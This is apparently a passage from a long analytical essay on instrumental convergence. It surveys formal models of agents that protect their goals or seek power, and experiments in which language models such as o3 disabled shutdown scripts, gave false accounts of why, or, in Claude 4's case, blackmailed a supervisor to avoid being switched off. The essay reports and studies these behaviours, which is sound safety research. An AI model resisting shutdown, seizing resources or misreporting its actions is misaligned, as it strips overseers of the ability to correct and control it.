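|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation | Equally at every step up to a fixed horizon |
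| Goal-seeking | Reaching its goal, which it can do only once | Half as much with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Equally at every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it would have thought unlikely | Only at one fixed step |

None of these agents gets utility for being alive. The goal-seeking agent has no reason to stay on once it has reached its goal, because it can't reach the goal again and nothing else gives it utility. Until then, it gets more utility the sooner it reaches the goal, so it may risk being destroyed to save time. Suppose a safe route would reach the goal at step 3, which is worth 1/8. A shortcut would reach it at step 2, which is worth 1/4, but has a 40% chance of destroying the agent. The shortcut is worth 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the safe route, so the agent takes it.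 A reinforcement-learning agent would gain nothing by getting a reward one step sooner, and the shortcut would put all its later rewards at risk. The reinforcement-learning agent also has no reason to stay on once it has passed its horizon.

The knowledge-seeking agent is a real example of how much the scale can matter. Its utility is minus the probability it gave to its history, so a history with a probability of 0.01 has a utility of −0.01. If the agent could die and death counted as 0, death would be better than any history in which it survived. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses 1 minus the probability instead, because its framework needs utilities between 0 and 1. The same history then has a utility of 0.99, and death, still counted as 0, is the worst outcome. For an agent that cannot die, the added 1 makes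 no difference to its choices.

### Which utility function judges the future

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that an agent will protect its final goals, and others tried to prove it. *Gödel Machines* describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful and that making it now is better than continuing to search for another. In 2009 Schmidhuber concluded that such a program could replace even its utility function, but only if the replacement was useful according to the current one. For example, a program whose goal is to win at chess could adopt the goal of playing checkers only after proving that the change would help it win more chess games.

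In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proved a similar result for agents that calculate instead of searching for proofs. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy that it will follow from then on. Changing its utility function is one way of changing its policy. It evaluates every option with its present utility function. The proof supposes that the agent does change its policy, and derives a contradiction:

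1. The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so the new policy must be worth more than the old one.
2. There must then be some observation after which the new policy would be worth more than the old one from that point on.
3. But after every observation, the old policy already selects the best available combination of action and next policy. Nothing can be worth more than that, so the agent never changes its policy.

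Hibbard's proof also assumes that the discount factor is constant and that the environment cannot read or change the agent's program. If an agent's discount factor were going to fall next week, the agent would expect its choices then to be too impatient by its present standards, and might rewrite itself now to prevent them.

The ban on others reading the agent's program matters because an agent can gain by letting them see that it has changed. *AGI Safety Literature Review*, by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier to deal with. Suppose the pi machine could rent hardware and pay later. After paying, it would produce 0.4 a step, compared with 0.2 on its own hardware, so the deal is worth 4.0 to it and carrying on alone is worth 2.0. But once it had the hardware, it would do better to keep it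 and not pay. The owner can read its program, predicts this and refuses. If the machine rewrites its utility function so that breaking a contract has very low utility, the owner agrees. The rewrite therefore gains the machine 2.0, measured by the utility function it is about to give up.

Everitt and colleagues found that a maximiser protects its utility function only if it evaluates the future in a particular way. They imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. The interface has a bug, which lets the agent type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which of three kinds of agent it is:

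- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how its altered self would play.

Everitt and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that good chess earns an average of 0.6 a step. After the change, the agent would have no reason to play well and would earn 0.1 a step by its original standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, counting from the next step:

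| Agent | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command that changes its utility function, and then only has to make sure that nobody changes it back. In the worst case, according to Everitt and colleagues, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only about staying on to enjoy its perfect score. An agent can therefore abandon the goal it was built with and still fight to preserve itself. In a milder outcome, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

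The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options. It might type the command by chance, or damage its own circuits, because it doesn't expect either to affect how it plays. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone, but it may still rewrite its code to run faster, since that does no harm by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will keep acting optimally by its original utility function, however it changes itself.

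This result is stronger than Hibbard's. His proof assumes that an agent that finds two policies equally good keeps the one it has, so it shows only that at least one of the best policies never changes. That is true even of ignorant agents, which could still ruin themselves if they broke ties differently. Everitt and colleagues showed that none of the best policies for a realistic agent leads to harmful changes, however it breaks ties. Their result covers only the agent's changes to itself, so a realistic agent might still hack the chess program to report wins that never took place.

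The utility function doesn't need to penalise self-modification or even mention it, which supports Hibbard's view that agents have no separate motive to protect their goals. A realistic agent will also resist when the designers try to correct a mistake in the utility function, unless they have found a design that makes it accept correction. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning.

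### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Tarsney states the usual view, that a rational paperclip maximiser will by default want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rationality gives agents some bias towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are picked at random. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goals.

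Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's thesis covers agents with almost any final goal, including pointless ones, so it can appeal only to means-rationality. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, a two-day job. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it. On the first day, she wants a blue wall and works on it. On the second she stops, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal she has. They conclude that she is never means-irrational.

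In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion in which Southan defended the paper, one critic replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that her decision will prevent it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for her to deprive herself of the means to finish tomorrow, for example by throwing away the paint. But they make an exception when she gives up the goal itself, because she then never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she rejects a necessary means to something she wants now, whether or not she ever fails to achieve a goal.

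The critic seems right about agents whose goals concern the world. Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about its colour. If a hired painter were certain to finish the job, she could give up the goal and lose nothing by her present standards. Keeping the goal is a means to a blue wall, like keeping the paint, and it is hard to see why giving up one should be irrational but not the other.

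Other critics thought that Southan and colleagues must have an unusual kind of agent in mind. An agent that scores every future state by its present goal will protect that goal. An agent that scores each state by whatever goal it will have then will want to switch immediately to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Everitt and colleagues call the first kind realistic and the second hedonistic. Southan rejected both descriptions, arguing that giving up a goal need not satisfy anything and only doesn't dissatisfy anything. An agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal when the failure happens.

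One way to make this precise is to have the agent count only failures at goals that it still has when it fails. If Marian is certain to finish the wall, she expects no failures whether she keeps the goal or drops it, so she is indifferent, as the ignorant agent was. But if she has a 10% chance of failing if she keeps the goal, keeping it leads to 0.1 expected failures and dropping it leads to none. An agent that minimised this number would drop every goal that it might not achieve, which would make it useless to whoever built it.

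Southan does not predict that AI systems will behave like this, and calls the argument narrow. It can be rational for an agent to keep a goal, because keeping it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. AI systems may also protect their goals for reasons unrelated to instrumental rationality. One critic expects people to build systems that protect their goals, because people roughly do so themselves and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that don't. If so, the forecast depends partly on what developers are likely to build, and is less general than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted.

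Hibbard's vocabulary is clearer than theirs on this question. If we say only that Marian has the goal of painting the wall, we leave open how she now values a future in which the wall is unpainted and she doesn't mind. A utility function defined on histories has to assign that future a number. If we know that number and know that she will choose using today's function, we can work out whether she presses the button.

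### What Hibbard's equations leave out

Hibbard illustrates self-protection with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which attacks the crew after lip-reading their plan to turn it off. His equations can't describe HAL, because of limits he concedes in his book. In equation (2), an observation follows every action, so the agent cannot die. Equation (1) uses the same utility function at every step, and equation (3) determines every future action, so they can't represent tampering. In *Model-based Utility Functions* he adds that the framework does not include the agent's physical implementation.

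The more flexible models support part of Hibbard's view. Their agents protect themselves or their goals only when doing so raises the value they calculate, and none needs a drive to live. But his claim that the utility function expresses an agent's entire motivation came from a framework in which nobody could switch the agent off or rewrite it. The three chess agents start with the same utility function, discount factor and bug, yet one overwrites the function, another has no preference, and the third defends it. Their shared utility function can't explain this difference, which comes from how each agent evaluates a future in which it has changed.

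Hibbard could reply that the hedonistic agent was never maximising the utility function for chess, and that its real utility function ranks futures by how satisfied it will be in them. Some utility function fits any behaviour, so he could find one that fits this agent, but it would not be the one its designers wrote. Even if they had described good chess perfectly, the machine would still have replaced their description with a function that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues think designers should take extra care to avoid building hedonistic agents, since reinforcement learning, the basis of many AI systems, can create this incentive. If a machine can rewrite itself, correcting its utility function, as Hibbard proposes, works only if the machine also uses the corrected function to decide whether to keep it.

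## The agent with a randomly drawn utility function: convergence as a statistical tendency

Each agent discussed so far has had a particular utility function, and its interest in staying on depended on the details. Omohundro and Bostrom made a claim about advanced agents in general, which no single example can settle. One way to test it is to keep the agent's surroundings fixed, vary its utility function, and count how often each action is best. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, whose lead author is the AI researcher Alexander Turner, does this with proofs. Hibbard's complaint about drives does not apply to the result, because the count requires no motive in the agent beyond its utility function.

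### Counting utility functions

In a made-up example, an agent stands between two doors. The left door switches it off for good. The right door leads to a hallway, from which the agent can settle in a library, a workshop or a garden. The agent cares only about where it ends up. We know nothing else about its goals, so we draw a utility between 0 and 1 for each of the four end states, independently and from the same distribution. Each end state is equally likely to get the highest utility, and three of the four are behind the right door, so that door is best three times in four.

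The proofs reshuffle the values of a utility function among the states and do not rely on random draws. For example, a function that favours being off might assign 10 to off, 5 to the library, 3 to the workshop and 0 to the garden. These four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Off gets the 10 in six of them, and the right door is best in the other 18. In the paper's sense, an action tends to be optimal if, whichever function we start from, it is best in at least as many of the reshuffled versions as the alternative is.

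Turner's model scores the agent step by step. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these numbers along its path. The power of a state s is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power of s = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of (V(s) − R(s))

γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hallway has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

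The two main results both assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and a policy that is fully optimal for its reward function. The first result holds for any discount factor. It requires that, once we relabel states by swapping them in pairs, the futures available after one action include a step-for-step copy of those available after the other. The agent must also be unable to reach the states in question except by taking one of these two actions now. Few environments meet these conditions exactly. The two-door example doesn't, because the hallway adds a step to every future on the right. If the hallway had a random reward of its own, an agent with a discount factor of 0 would compare only the hallway's reward with the reward for being off, and would go right half the time.

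The second result covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, which amounts to a discount factor of 1. Only the state or cycle of states in which the agent settles then affects its average reward. An action tends to be best if the places where it lets the agent settle include a copy of those the alternative allows, and if neither set overlaps with anywhere else the agent could settle. The two doors meet these conditions. Being off is a single state that the agent can never leave, so agents with several other places to settle tend to avoid it. Similarly, if a ghost in the video game Pac-Man will kill the player on the left and thousands of endings remain open in other directions, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

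The best action does not always lead to more power. In an example from the paper's appendix, one position has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the second is the better choice two times in three. This can happen when the route to more power is longer. Suppose a northern road reaches the library, the workshop and the garden, while a shorter eastern road reaches only the first two. Patient agents go north if they like the garden best and east otherwise.

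### Taking resources from a place the agent doesn't care about

Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources directly, in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources it has sent there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent maximises the total utility of the regions' final states.

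Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of it has the same utility. Anything the agent does there is then only a means. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for such a region a "cheap lunch" if it produces resources and returns whatever it used, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy that went into making it. They prove that if the agent could achieve higher utility elsewhere with the resources produced than without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

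In one of their examples, the universe is made of bits, each of which is 1, 0 or burnt. Burning a bit yields a unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 uses one unit. In a small made-up version, people live in a region that reads 1011, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in a second region that reads 0000.

Leave the people's region alone: burn two bits of the second region and change the other two, for a utility of 2

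Use the people's region: burn all four of its bits and change all four in the second region, for a utility of 4

The agent burns the people's region, and would do so even if it cared a little about them. If the untouched region were worth 1.5 to the agent, leaving it alone would score 3.5, less than the 4 from burning it. If it were worth 3, leaving it alone would score 5, and the agent would keep out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove in general that the agent takes the resources as long as it values the untouched region less than what the resources would add elsewhere.

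They use the model to answer people who expect powerful machines to ignore humanity because space has more energy than the Earth. An agent can take energy from both, so it would have reason to spare the Earth only if stripping it takes more resources than it yields. They accept that such an agent would trade with people, but only while trade brings in more than force would.

This argument applies separately to every utility function that is indifferent to a region and has a use for what is there. It involves no counting, so it is closer to Hibbard's way of thinking. Like Hibbard, Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend choosing a utility function with the right incentives for the places where people live. Their other remedy is not to build powerful maximisers. But the model leaves out much that matters in practice. The agent knows exactly what its actions will do, and it stands outside the universe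 it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only awkwardly.

### States or histories

Both models assign utility to states of the world, whereas Hibbard assigns it to histories, which include the agent's own actions, and this changes the count.

Hibbard's agent cannot die, so after taking the left door it goes on choosing actions, although nothing responds to them any more. If three action sequences can follow either door, there are six possible histories, three beginning on the left and three on the right. If we draw a utility for each history independently, the best one is equally likely to be any of the six, so each door is best half the time. Reshuffling the utilities gives the same answer. If we pair each history on the left with one on the right and swap their utilities, every function that favoured the left door becomes one that favours the right.

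A longer version shows which part of the history is responsible. The agent now makes ten further choices, with three options each time, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of choices. On the right, each choice takes it to one of the three rooms, while on the left it sees a dark screen whatever it does.

| Utility depends on | Possibilities on the left | Possibilities on the right | How often the right door is best |
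|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Everything the agent observes | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| Everything it observes and does | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

Defining utility over histories doesn't by itself remove the tendency toward convergence. If utility depends only on what the agent observes, the tendency is far stronger than when it depends on states. The tendency disappears when utility can also depend directly on each of the agent's actions.

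Turner later worked through a similar case in which an agent watches an image and changes one pixel at a time. If it changes the first pixel at the start, its later actions have no effect. He found the same pattern. Convergence was very strong for utility over observations, moderate for utility over states, and absent for utility over actions and observations together. He wrote that the best policies for this last kind of function tend to look like random twitching. This is the statistical form of the objection that any behaviour fits some utility function.

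This result means that both sides need an extra assumption. Hibbard accepted Omohundro's forecast that machines would protect themselves and gather resources, but nothing in Hibbard's framework favours it. He has to assume that the utility functions people write will be about something in the world, such as digits or human health, and will mostly ignore which actions produced it. Bostrom's claim needs the same assumption. His "wide range of final goals" can't mean nearly every utility function a mathematician could write down, because agents with those functions would get as much utility switched off as switched on.

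The addition is reasonable, because nobody would fill in the last row of the table with 118,098 unrelated numbers. For example, a function that counts digits of pi gives the same score to every history with the same digits in it, and a machine that is off computes no digits.

Preferences about actions may also be only part of what an agent wants. Tarsney suggests that the tendency could remain despite such preferences, because if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to dislike seeking power as to like it. Suppose half of all agents choose purely by which door they like, with each door equally popular, and the other half care only about the end state. Then the right door is best for 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 62.5% of all agents, which is less than 75% but still a majority.

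### Random desires and three kinds of bias

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly drawn desires. Her desires are about possible worlds, which include what she does as well as what happens. How well one world satisfies her is independent of how well any other does. Gallow proves that, for any two courses of action, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other.

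With three or more options, Sia may still favour some over others. Suppose one act leads to a single outcome for certain, a second to either of two with equal chances, and a third to any of four with equal chances. If the utilities follow a normal distribution, the first act is best 38% of the time, the second 33% and the third 29%. Averaging over several outcomes brings an act's expected utility closer to the middle, so an act that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow sees no reason to think this favours Bostrom's list. Improving her own intelligence, for example, would leave more to chance, because Sia would be less able to predict what she would do next.

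She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose later between two prizes if she keeps them, but is certain to take the second if she changes them. She can then reach two worlds by keeping her desires and only one by changing them, so if each world's utility is drawn independently, keeping them is best two times in three.

The third bias is towards acts that leave Sia more choices later. Suppose that on each of ten days she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If she must eventually take a prize, nine of her ten possible plans begin by waiting. This bias remains even though Sia cares about her own actions, because taking a prize removes the later choices. In the example with six histories, both doors left the agent the same number of later choices, so this bias favoured neither.

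But keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. More of her plans begin with pulling the trigger than with the safe option, so if her desires are random she will probably pull it, whereas an agent that wanted to go on living would take the safe option.

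A critic replied online that most agents with random goals would start with steps such as improving technology, because these give them more control over the world later. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases. More plans begin with a step that opens up more choices, which makes an agent more likely to take it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to take it. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

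The critic then objected that comparing two particular plans, as Gallow does, misses the point, because any two plans could be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans began with the same step. The critic also described a case meant to avoid both biases, in which the agent adjusts the state of the world in small steps and technology makes each step ten times larger without adding any actions. Suppose a dial stands at 0 and the agent wants it at 5. With steps of 0.01, it needs 500 moves. If it spends one move on technology, it needs 51 in all.

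This works for any distant setting the agent might want, but it assumes that the agent cares about the dial. If every sequence of moves had its own unrelated utility, as Gallow's assumptions allow, reaching 5 sooner would be no advantage. So Gallow and the critic disagree mainly about which desires are worth considering, much as in the choice between states and histories. The critic's assumption seems closer to the goals that people give machines, but accepting it means no longer assuming that we know nothing about what the agent wants.

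### When options cannot be ranked by power

Tarsney starts from equally little knowledge of an agent's goals, but he lets utility depend only on final outcomes. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite, that we can't rule out any utility function in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. In his simplest sense of power, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could from the other position, with the same probabilities, and more besides. He proves that, under these assumptions, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

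He thinks this covers survival, with a little idealisation. An agent that is on can do nothing and let events take their course, which is all it could do if it were off, but it also has other options. Free information is similar, since an agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices are harder to classify, because each option allows something that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. A version of his counterexample has four possible outcomes. With the first option, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. With the second, it picks one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, and the other three have 1/6 each.

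| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the option that protects it against the bad outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the option that gives it a better chance of getting that one. To predict which option a machine will choose, we would have to know which kind of agent its makers tend to produce.

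The difficulty shrinks as the power on offer grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no maximiser would prefer another position. Suppose an agent values four outcomes at 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and each is equally likely if it doesn't seek power. Its expected utility is then 0.475, so it would accept up to a 52.5% risk of the worst outcome if it would otherwise gain absolute power. An agent that already expected 0.95 would accept a risk of only 5%. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may offer little information about agents in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

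### From staying on to catastrophe

According to Thorstad, the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival needs the claim that a wide range of agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems do not support this claim. A theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people might fail to stop agents that set out to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that agents would set out to do it. "Power" in Turner's sense is also only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want that ability for a benign goal, such as saving the whales.

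The resource model partly fills this gap, since its agent strips the region where people live. But the agent does this only if it cares too little about those people, and Thorstad doubts that developers will build agents like that. He points out that the language model GPT-4o refused, giving moral reasons, when he asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research. This is evidence that the model understood the moral objection, but weaker evidence of how a system would act if it had the opportunity, because a system can describe the right choice without making it.

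Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as states in which it counts sheep. If the left door led to 97 such states, out of 100 end states in total, it would be the best choice 97% of the time with independent draws. Either most agents really would go there, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or agents would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. In the second case, Thorstad argues, the number of states behind each door is a poor guide to what agents will do, and so is the original theorem.

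The second alternative is surely right, and it undermines the argument that relies on counting alone. But the forecast for particular machines has another basis. A utility function that counts digits of pi gives all 97 sheep-counting states a score of zero, the same as the off state, so the pi machine avoids Dreamland for the same reason it avoids being off. To make it go there, the designers would have to change its utility function so that it valued counting sheep.

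Thorstad's last objection concerns reshuffling. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but he was never at much risk of having it, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would not increase the risk. Similarly, a machine that came out of a reasonable training process willing to be switched off did not get that way by luck. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* concedes part of this, noting that some reshuffled versions may be much more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to specify one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

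Turner now thinks this line of work has little practical relevance. He stands by the mathematics of his results on histories, but says that trained systems are not optimal and that the reward function is not the system's goal, because it mainly serves to adjust the system's internal settings during training. He and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli have since extended the theorems to decision procedures that need not be optimal, as long as their designers can easily aim them at different targets. This removes one unrealistic assumption, but we still need to find out which targets training produces.

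### What kind of tendency this is

The 75% figure describes a building with two doors and a collection of utility functions, not a tendency within an individual agent. An agent whose function favours being off goes through the left door. Similarly, if three quarters of the drivers at a junction turn right, it doesn't follow that any of them has a general tendency to turn right. Hibbard's description of the individual agent is therefore compatible with everything Turner and Tarsney proved.

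Omohundro's definition of a drive fits the mathematics less well. He expected a drive to be present unless someone explicitly counteracted it, but in one case out of four the agent prefers to be off although nobody has counteracted anything. The percentage also depends on which utility functions we include and how heavily we weight them, as the change from states to histories showed. For real machines, we should include the functions that developers might actually produce, and we can learn what those are only from evidence about developers and their methods.

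A single agent can also have the tendency in a second sense. The chess robot would have moved its cord even if its makers had built it to play checkers or compute pi. This is a fact about how the robot's choice depends on its goal, and nobody could find it by examining a utility function that mentions only chess. It explains why someone who knew the robot was playing a game, but not which one, could still have predicted what it would do when the technician reached for the plug. It is also useful to a designer worried about having specified the wrong goal, because most such mistakes would leave the machine just as resistant to being switched off.

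## Language models that interfered with shutdown: a drive or a way to finish the task

Developers train a language model to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems whose answers a computer can check. They do not write a utility function into it, and the finished model need not contain anything like Hibbard's equations. His argument therefore applies only by analogy, with the task in the model's instructions taking the place of the utility function. On this view, a model that blocks its own shutdown does so only because it could not finish the task otherwise. The competing view is that the model has a standing drive to keep running, perhaps because running was a means that became an end during training.

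### Palisade's experiments

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each model had to solve a short series of easy maths problems on a computer that it controlled by typing commands. Partway through, it received a notice that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the task unfinished. Some models disabled the shutdown program and went on to the remaining problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of the first 100 runs.

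When the researchers then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet always complied with this instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it. Some readers objected that the instruction conflicted with the order to complete the task, so Palisade tried clearer wordings. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was incomplete.

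When the researchers asked the models why they had interfered, the models often said they had needed to finish the task. These answers are weak evidence because some were plainly false. One model said it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when its instructions were the opposite.

Schlatter and colleagues also tested directly for a survival motive. Changing "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced interference by o3 but not by the other models. Warning a model that the computer held its only copy and that the model would never run again substantially increased interference in every model they tested.

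Their later paper covered thirteen models, of which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

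### Changing the instructions

In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a study of why models resist shutdown in this setting. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown until the notice arrives | 7% |
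| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that shutdown outranks everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the notice arrives after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted Gemini as complying only when it went ahead with the shutdown immediately, which it did in 7% of runs. The other 93% were not necessarily sabotage, because a model that first saved its work or handed in its answers early also failed to comply. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage.

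In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. (Palisade had used 1,000 runs for each condition and found 23% for the same model and instructions.)

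Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it interfered to finish the task. Whenever it had been told to allow shutdown and failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish, or at least to save its progress. It also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the failures in the original version, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures after an advance instruction.

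In the discussion that followed, a critic compared the experiment to a maths quiz in which someone has told you to hand over your pen if asked, so it would be strange to hide it. One of the researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. If you had just found the key to the next door and a voice announced that taking it would end the game early, you might well assume that you were meant to get round the announcement.

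A Palisade researcher later replied that the organisation had never claimed to have found a general survival motive, and that he too thought the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But he did not accept that clearer instructions settle the question, because Palisade's clearest wording had not eliminated resistance in every model, and because someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. When Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wordings in its own environment, they also worked less well than the team's wordings.

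### Which description fits

If a model interferes with shutdown only to finish its task, the interference should stop once the task is finished or once allowing shutdown clearly takes priority over the task. If the model has a standing drive to keep running, the interference should continue in both cases. The first chess robot stopped guarding its power cord when no games were left, while the version that got five extra points for being on at midnight kept guarding it.

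On this test, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini behaved like the first robot, but the results do not rule out a drive to stay on. A made-up calculation shows why, although language models do not work out sums like these. Suppose finishing the task counts for 10, obeying the shutdown notice for 8, and staying on for its own sake for some unknown amount s.

Task unfinished: resisting scores 10 + s, complying scores 8

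Task finished: resisting scores s, complying scores 8

A model with no drive resists in the first case, and a model with a drive of any strength up to 8 complies in the second. Perfect compliance therefore limits how strong the drive can be but does not show that it is zero. Google DeepMind's team accepted that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but thought this environment was too noisy to measure it. To detect a weak drive, an experiment would need to leave the model with no task to finish and no order to obey.

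The models' response to the "never run again" warning is the best evidence for a drive in Palisade's experiments. But the warning could also have made the task seem more urgent, because a model that will never run again cannot finish it later. Or the models may have recognised a familiar story and played the part of a machine facing death, a possibility that Schlatter and colleagues raise.

A commenter on their article tested the warning with clearer instructions, which said that a model scored points for solving the problems unless a shutdown notice arrived, and then only for letting the shutdown happen. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. When he added a warning much like Palisade's, o4-mini avoided shutdown twice, and o3 and codex-mini never did. He concluded that a survival instinct hardly counts as one if it gives way whenever the current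 task requires shutdown. That seems right for these three models, though he had adjusted the wording by trial and error on two of them.

Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain. It kept resisting after Palisade had said that shutdown should go ahead even if the task was incomplete, as we would expect if it had a drive to avoid shutdown. But its rate of resistance fell from 67% to 2% when the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, so any such drive was weaker than its readiness to follow a sufficiently emphatic order. It may instead have given the task more weight than the other models did. Running Grok 4 with the shutdown notice after the task, as Google DeepMind did with three other models, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

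A better-known experiment gives ambiguous evidence of a drive. Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that models in these scenarios sometimes reasoned about the organisation's interests instead of their own. The model could also preserve its goal only through a harmful act, which may have led it to treat the situation as a problem to solve.

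### The same sub-goal in every new task

Some critics thought Google DeepMind's explanation did little to reduce the danger. In the online discussion, one of the authors distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its assigned task. In the general kind, training has led the model to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The author thought the narrow kind, together with a tendency to follow instructions, explained all the results.

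A critic replied that people had been worried about the narrow kind all along. Suppose a model gets a different utility function in each conversation. Nearly all of these functions are easier to maximise if the model stays on, so each time it works out that it should avoid shutdown. It would behave much like a model with a standing drive to stay on, even though no goal lasted from one conversation to the next. This resembles the agent with a randomly drawn utility function, except that one model gets many such functions in turn.

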